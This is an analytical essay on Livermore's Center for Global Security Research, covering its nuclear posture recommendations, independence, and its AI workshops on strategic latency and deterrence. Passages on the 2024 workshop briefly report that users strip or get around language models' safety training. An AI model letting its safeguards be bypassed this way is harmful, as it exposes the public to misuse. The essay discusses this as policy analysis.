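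The group judged that war between major powers was becoming more likely. It cited Russia's wars against Ukraine, China's rapid nuclear buildup, North Korea's growing arsenal, and cooperation among Russia, China, North Korea and Iran. It thought the United States had planned its forces for one war but might face two.

It recommended that the Pentagon prepare to put back the warheads it had removed from missiles under New START, and do so if the treaty's limits lapsed, as they did in February 2026. It also called for a nuclear cruise missile for the Navy within five years, stronger missile defenses, and more allied spending on conventional forces. It left room for diplomacy, provided that any restraint was mutual.

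Roberts's views on nuclear weapons had changed since the 2010 posture review he directed, which retired the Navy's previous nuclear cruise missile and ruled out new warheads. The 2025 report recommends a replacement missile as soon as possible and criticizes the United States for having rejected "new" nuclear weapons. Russia and China changed a great deal in those 15 years, so it was reasonable for him to change his mind. The report is less convincing on how the arms control treaties collapsed. Its section on the subject lists a series of Russian violations but leaves out the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, which Moscow has complained about ever since.

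### Diplomacy among three powers

In May 2026 the Center held a two-day workshop on what the United States, Russia and China might negotiate now that New START had expired. Peczeli, Hoffman and colleagues (2026) compiled the questions and readings in *Back from the Brink?*. They asked what the three governments would want to discuss, what they *should* want to discuss, and which opportunities were practical. Ford spoke by video on the second day. Roberts had asked Ford to compare the world's political order with its nuclear one, according to *Political Order and Nuclear Order* (Ford, 2026).

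The organizers took several of their terms from the Trump administration and titled one session "An America Freed from Nuclear Coercion and Rejecting Unilateral Restraint." The readings begin with officials such as Secretary of State Marco Rubio, who argued that limiting only the United States and Russia no longer made sense while China was building up.

But the list also includes people who disagree. Fiona Cunningham found little evidence that China wants the kind of competitive nuclear posture the superpowers had in the Cold War. If she is right, some of the American buildup would be a response to a Chinese plan that may not exist. Wu Riqiang wanted Beijing to see more value in reassuring its rivals, and Washington to hold back on its own strategic weapons. Li Bin reported a belief among Chinese scholars that the United States is abandoning strategic stability while asking China to discuss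 it. None of the three was writing about Roberts or the Center, but these are serious objections to the 2025 report's picture of China.

### Can a center inside a weapons laboratory be independent?

Under Lehman the Center described its research as "independent." It now uses the word "nonpartisan" instead. Both American parties support keeping a nuclear arsenal, so a center could be nonpartisan and still share the outlook of the laboratory it belongs to.

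The conflict of interest is obvious. *Sustaining the Nuclear Peace* calls for faster investment in the NNSA's capacity to produce weapons and for studies of additional weapon concepts, and Livermore would do some of that work. Roberts has also served on an advisory group for US Strategic Command, which operates the nuclear forces.

The usual safeguard is a disclaimer that authors speak for themselves. Roberts states that his monograph gives personal views that nobody should attribute to the Laboratory or its sponsors, and the study group's members made a similar statement. Such disclaimers protect an author's freedom to disagree, but they don't affect whom the Center hires or which questions it chooses. Publishing everything openly is a better safeguard because outsiders can check the reasoning, and regularly assigning readings from opponents is too.

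No published criticism of the Center itself has turned up, which may be due more to its low profile than to agreement with it. People who know its work have treated it as useful. For example, the Heritage Foundation's *A Nuclear Posture Review for the Next Administration*, from a conservative think tank, urged officials to draw on the Center's study of China as a second nuclear peer.

Advocates of abolishing nuclear weapons oppose Roberts's case for them, and many support the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. They object to deterrence itself. His study group replied that the treaty threatens the American protection that has discouraged allies from building their own bombs, but the group also favored talking with the treaty's supporters. Neither side can prove its case from the record, because either deterrence or luck could explain why nuclear weapons have not been used in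 war for eight decades.

The Laboratory draws the most direct criticism. Tri-Valley CAREs, a local watchdog group, objects to its budget, safety record and plans for plutonium. The group's *What's New* reports that in November 2025 the NNSA dropped a promised round of public involvement before expanding plutonium work at Livermore. The group also cites the NNSA's evaluation of the Laboratory for 2025 as evidence of persistent safety failures. On August 6, 2026, the anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, protesters gathered at the Laboratory's gate to demand the abolition of nuclear weapons. The Laboratory generally defends itself by saying that the country needs a safe and reliable deterrent, which does not address the complaint about public consultation.

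Readers can reasonably judge the Center's work on Russian and Chinese strategy on its merits, since it uses open sources and rival experts can contest it. They have more reason for caution when its papers recommend new weapons or larger production lines, because the Laboratory stands to gain if the government agrees.

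## How did the Center come to study artificial intelligence, and what has it concluded?

The Center's work on artificial intelligence (AI) grew out of its earlier interest in civilian technologies with military uses. Under Ronald Lehman, its staff had studied computer attacks on infrastructure, and in 2005 and 2006 Lehman and Eileen Vergino lectured on "WMD latency." Zachary Davis, a senior fellow who had worked for Congress, the State Department and the National Counterproliferation Center, broadened that idea into what he called "strategic latency."

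### Strategic latency

Davis (2011), in *Strategic Latency and World Order*, defined strategic latency as a condition in which technologies that could bring military or economic advantage remain untapped. He was puzzled by how often they stay untapped. Scores of countries run nuclear reactors, and many of them face serious threats, but only nine have nuclear weapons. Chemical and biological weapons have also spread less than one would expect, given how easily countries can get the technology. Davis concluded that access to technology had not been the main limit.

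Japan was one of his examples. It runs reactors for electricity, has ready access to plutonium, builds civilian rockets, and has an excellent nonproliferation record. Davis described Japan as "a few screwdriver turns" away from a bomb, and he thought continued confidence in American protection might determine whether it stayed there. If Japan lost that confidence, its neighbors would have to see the same reactors and rockets differently. Latency therefore depends partly on assurance, one of the Center's main subjects.

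Japan has not taken that step. The gunmen who attacked Mumbai in November 2008 did use civilian technology for violence, though it was much simpler technology. Davis listed email, the internet, satellite navigation, BlackBerry phones, satellite images and live television coverage among the tools in their plan, all of which were commercially available to the public. The attackers killed with guns and explosives, but these tools helped them plan and coordinate the attack, and export controls could hardly have kept such everyday products out of their hands.

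Governments could once control many dangerous technologies because they had invented them in secret. Davis wrote that by 2011 new ones were coming more often from private companies, and officials were struggling to keep up. He still thought export controls were useful, partly because a buyer who evades them reveals bad intentions. He also wanted governments to hold back from turning new technologies into weapons, be open about their research, and agree on norms against the worst uses. He worried most about cyber warfare, space weapons, deliberate changes to the climate, and small-scale manufacturing, and did not include AI in that list.

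Davis, Lehman and Michael Nacht edited a 2014 collection on the idea, *Strategic Latency and World Power*. Its official catalog entry gives the title as Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Strategic Latency and World Politics*. By 2018 the definition had shifted. In *Technology Innovation Is Great, But Strategy Is Better*, Blanken and Davis used "strategic latency" to mean the potential of emerging commercial technologies to shape or disrupt international security. This definition still covers the danger but leaves out the puzzle about restraint, which was the more original part of the 2011 article.

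### Red, white and blue

In February 2018 the Center published a second collection, *Strategic Latency* (Davis and Nacht, 2018), with chapters grouped by color. The "red" chapters cover technologies that adversaries might acquire and whether US intelligence could give warning. The "blue" chapters cover how the US government gets new technology into service, and the "white" chapters provide history and political context. The collection gave latency a practical agenda inside the US government, whereas the 2011 article had been mostly about the world as a whole.

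One of the 18 chapters was about AI. In it, the futurist James Canton surveyed how AI and very large data collections might change intelligence work. Other contributors doubted that the newest technologies deserved so much attention. Wes Spain examined threats that had caused alarm but never arrived, and argued that people and institutions have incentives to exaggerate some dangers. Joseph Pilat argued that few if any current technologies could match the nuclear revolution. AI would not count as a true strategic weapon by that standard.

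Daniel Tapia-Jimenez proposed a looser test, under which a technology is strategically important if it meets at least two of five criteria, including changing technical capabilities, how people interact and what they believe. AI easily passes that test. Pilat's standard is useful against hype, but it measures a technology mainly by its own military force, and AI has most of its military effect through other weapons, for example by finding hidden missiles for them to destroy.

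Davis (2021), in *Strategic Latency Unleashed*, continued the series with a 581-page volume on what new technology meant for special operations forces.

### The first meetings on AI

The Center's earliest known event devoted to AI was a roundtable on June 29, 2018, held with Technology for Global Security, a nonprofit now called the Institute for Security and Technology. The institute's *AI and International Security* reports that the participants, who included researchers, venture capitalists and people from industry, agreed that AI was not ready for military use. Systems at the time that were very good at one task could not transfer that skill to an unrelated one, and they worked only in constrained settings, unlike a war zone. These limits matter more the faster a battle moves, because people have less time to check a machine's output and so need the machine to be more predictable.

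A larger workshop followed at the Center on September 20 and 21. Its question was whether the United States would have to rethink nuclear deterrence by the end of the next decade (Loss 2018, *Annotated Bibliography for Workshop*). *Assessing the Strategic Effects of Artificial Intelligence* (Gasser, Loss and Reddie 2018) records that participants disagreed about how seriously to take AI. Some said an AI arms race had already begun. Others thought people had exaggerated the consequences, because AI systems misread data and made strange mistakes, and researchers had little insight into how the systems reached their answers.

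Both groups could have been right. Governments may race for a technology that does not yet work because each fears a rival will get it working first.

The participants' main worry about nuclear stability was that AI could weaken a country's ability to retaliate. Like the Polaris submarines, mobile missiles on land can survive a surprise attack because they are hard to find. AI might sift enough images and sensor data to find them. Conventional weapons could then destroy them, and better missile defenses might stop any that survived and were launched. A government that feared such an attack might prepare to launch on warning, meaning before the incoming missiles landed, and would then have only minutes to rule out a false alarm. The participants thought no country could yet carry out a successful disarming strike, but that fear of one could be enough to undermine stability.

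They thought it highly unlikely that any leader would knowingly let a machine decide to launch nuclear weapons. They were also pessimistic about arms control, because most AI has civilian uses and inspectors would find it nearly impossible to verify limits. With the test ban, inspectors could at least measure the yield of an explosion.

### Davis on deterrence and surprise

Davis (2019) developed the workshop's ideas into a paper that March, *Artificial Intelligence on the Battlefield*. He cited the 2018 book when describing AI as "loaded with latent military potential," which explicitly links the Center's AI work to its older work. He mostly used "AI" to mean software that recognizes patterns in large amounts of data. He thought that human-like reasoning was a long way off, and that AI would mainly improve existing weapons, sensors and planning.

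Davis's most basic concern was that AI could make a surprise attack look more feasible. To use invented numbers, suppose an attacker can destroy 90 of a rival's 100 mobile missiles and intercept eight of the remaining ten, so that two get through. If AI raises the number destroyed to 95 and the defenses still intercept four in five, one gets through. That one could still destroy a city, so the attacker has little reason to feel safe, and Davis thought leaders would see this. But the rival's power to retaliate has fallen by half, and it cannot know how much further it will fall. Davis expected it to respond with decoys, hardened shelters and new weapons.

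Davis also saw benefits in Europe and Asia. Russia and China rely on networks of missiles and sensors to keep American forces at a distance, and AI could help the United States and its allies find and defeat these networks. Allies would then have more confidence in American promises. Davis added that success on the battlefield could be dangerous, because a country facing humiliating defeat might turn to nuclear weapons. Roberts dealt with the same problem at length the following year in his work on theories of victory.

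Davis also argued that competition in AI could be stabilizing if it preserved a balance of power, because rivals would catch up and no advantage would last. This is the weakest part of the paper, because he had already warned that uncertainty about the balance could lead to miscalculation and arms racing, and an AI balance is unusually hard to see. Analysts can count missile silos in satellite images, but the images don't show how well an adversary's targeting software works.

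Davis used "surprise" to mean accidents as much as attacks. Corrupted data could lead a system to pick the wrong target, and its operators might not notice because they could not see how it had reached its choice. An AI-guided cyberattack on nuclear command systems might convince a government that it had to use its weapons or lose them. AI systems belonging to different militaries, even friendly ones, could interact in ways nobody had planned.

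Davis argued that even an AI system that worked perfectly could be too fast, because it could speed up the military side of a crisis without taking the diplomacy into account. On October 19, 1962, three days into the Cuban Missile Crisis, General Curtis LeMay told President Kennedy that he saw no solution except immediate military action. Diplomats settled the crisis later that month.

He nevertheless judged, based on the AI of 2019, that the fundamental calculus of deterrence "remains sturdy." His view that human-like reasoning was far off now looks wrong, since general-purpose models write software and prove theorems. His concerns about bad data and speed remain relevant because they apply to any system that people trust but cannot check in time.

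### The January 2024 workshop

On January 17 and 18, 2024, 14 months after the release of ChatGPT, the Center brought together more than 50 people from government, the military, universities, think tanks and technical fields in the United States and allied countries. *Techno-Optimism, Geopolitics, and the Future of AI* (Buchanan, Christenson and colleagues, 2024) summarizes the seven panels. The organizers wanted technology developers and security experts to understand each other better, much as the Center's founders had in 1996. They also asked how AI and the security environment might shape each other.

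Participants broadly agreed that progress had been remarkable but disagreed about whether it could continue at the same pace into the early 2030s. Training was getting more expensive (OpenAI's GPT-4 had reportedly cost $100 million), and panelists expected a few countries and companies to keep control of the most advanced models. Open models, which anyone can download and modify, might still let others follow at lower cost.

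Those models also caused the sharpest policy dispute. Any user could remove their safeguards, and some participants feared what hostile governments or terrorists would do with the models. Others replied that models good enough for many kinds of misuse would be available anyway, and that a ban would slow research on defenses. Closed models were only somewhat safer, since users had found ways around their safeguards too.

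The participants were wary of naming a leader in the AI rivalry with Russia and China. China aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030, and its government could order new tools into use quickly, though censorship might hamper its language models. Russia was behind, but it might do well by copying others cheaply, and the war in Ukraine had given it battlefield data that China could use. The usual measures of success, such as spending, patents, publications and doctorates, could mislead. Several of the Center's preferred methods depend on such comparisons, and the participants acknowledged that poor measures were limiting wargames and net assessments.

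Participants were equally wary of claims that AI would transform small armed groups. An attacker still needs suitable data, working hardware and trained operators. Participants most often raised the danger of biological weapons, because the barriers to making them were already low.

The panel on nuclear weapons concluded that AI competition, and the use of AI in nuclear command and communications, posed little risk to stability. Panelists noted that no AI then used in nuclear decision-making could launch weapons autonomously. They saw low-risk roles for it in early warning, maintenance and sorting sensor data. They also expected AI to help both the side hiding weapons and the side trying to find them. For example, a navy might use an underwater decoy that imitates the sound of a submarine, while its rival trained software to tell the two apart. Seawater would continue to limit how far sensors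 could transmit their data.

The panelists' reasons do not fully support the conclusion. They also said AI would upset stability if it made nuclear forces much easier to destroy in a first strike, and they could not rule that out. They treated this as mostly separate from AI in command systems, but a government that doubts its weapons would survive has more reason to automate its response.

The participants advised Washington to give up any hope of monopolizing AI and to lead in setting international standards with its allies. That would require changing American secrecy and export rules, which made it hard for allies to join programs such as Replicator, the Pentagon's effort to field autonomous vehicles. At home, they wanted regulators to start early and revise their rules often. Possible tools included licensing, audits, and rules for reporting incidents.

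They also wanted governments to make more use of existing law. Someone who planned a biological attack with a chatbot's help would still have to produce the pathogen, and would probably commit a detectable crime in doing so. This approach is sensible, but it means waiting until someone is making the pathogen, which leaves the police very little room for error.

### What events have overtaken

In January 2024, panelists thought that Chinese imitations of ChatGPT had quickly hit a performance ceiling, but in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best Chinese open model was only about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The participants were right, however, that Beijing was warming to open models as a way around American export controls.

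Buchanan and her colleagues also wrote that errors and security flaws would prevent the US government from using language models in national security missions. The flaws persisted, but in July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

In cyberspace, a lack of money and skill has limited criminals' and other nonstate groups' use of AI less than expected. CyberScoop (November 2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, reported that attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models. British officials said the attacks were faster and cheaper than before, though not new in kind. The workshop had foreseen the misuse of open models, but not how soon cost would stop being much of an obstacle.

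### How much of the Center's work is about AI?

AI appears to be a recurring but fairly small subject at the Center for Global Security Research. None of the Center's five research areas is named for it, and the workshops of July 2025, December 2025 and May 2026 dealt with nuclear order, the three-way strategic balance and arms control.

The Center has people who know artificial intelligence. Brandon Kirk Williams, who helped write the 2024 summary, has been a fellow there, and Paige Gasser, who helped write the 2018 one, has been a nonresident fellow. Andrew Reddie of the University of California, Berkeley, whose research includes AI governance, was a nonresident fellow in July 2026, according to the UC Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation.

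The Laboratory's technical work on AI is separate from the Center's study of it. Davis described a Livermore project that used neural networks to search images, text and video for signs that a country was seeking nuclear weapons. He also noted that AI was helping scientists model nuclear effects without testing. People outside the Center also explain AI to officials. *AI in 8 Pages* (Giera, Gonzales and Donnison, 2025), a Laboratory report, is an introduction meant to connect the technology with policy.

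The Center's staff have studied how AI affects conflict and competition. None of its known AI studies is about alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. Davis and Nacht, however, mentioned scientists' warnings that powerful machines could misinterpret human intentions. Gasser and her coauthors wrote that whether automated systems would always respond to human preferences was "beyond the scope of the workshop." In 2024, panelists briefly discussed alignment, observing that companies train their models to refuse harmful requests and that users get around that training.

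Outside the Center, the debate has moved on to more capable systems. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang suggested that a rival's progress toward superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, could create an opening for a disarming preventive strike. Lonergan (2025) cited this as an example of hype in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*. Their suggestion extends the fear of surprise attack that the Center's participants discussed in 2018, although neither of the Center's two main AI workshops considered superintelligence as a cause.

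Leaving out alignment weakens one of the Center's more reassuring findings. The 2018 participants expected leaders to refuse to give a machine the authority to launch nuclear weapons. They may well be right, but leaders who keep that authority could still rely on a system that summarizes the evidence, ranks the options and gets something important wrong. The 2024 panelists warned that decision aids could have hidden flaws, and recommended learning more about them before using them. Judging whether such a system is safe enough requires technical research that the Center's workshops did not cover.
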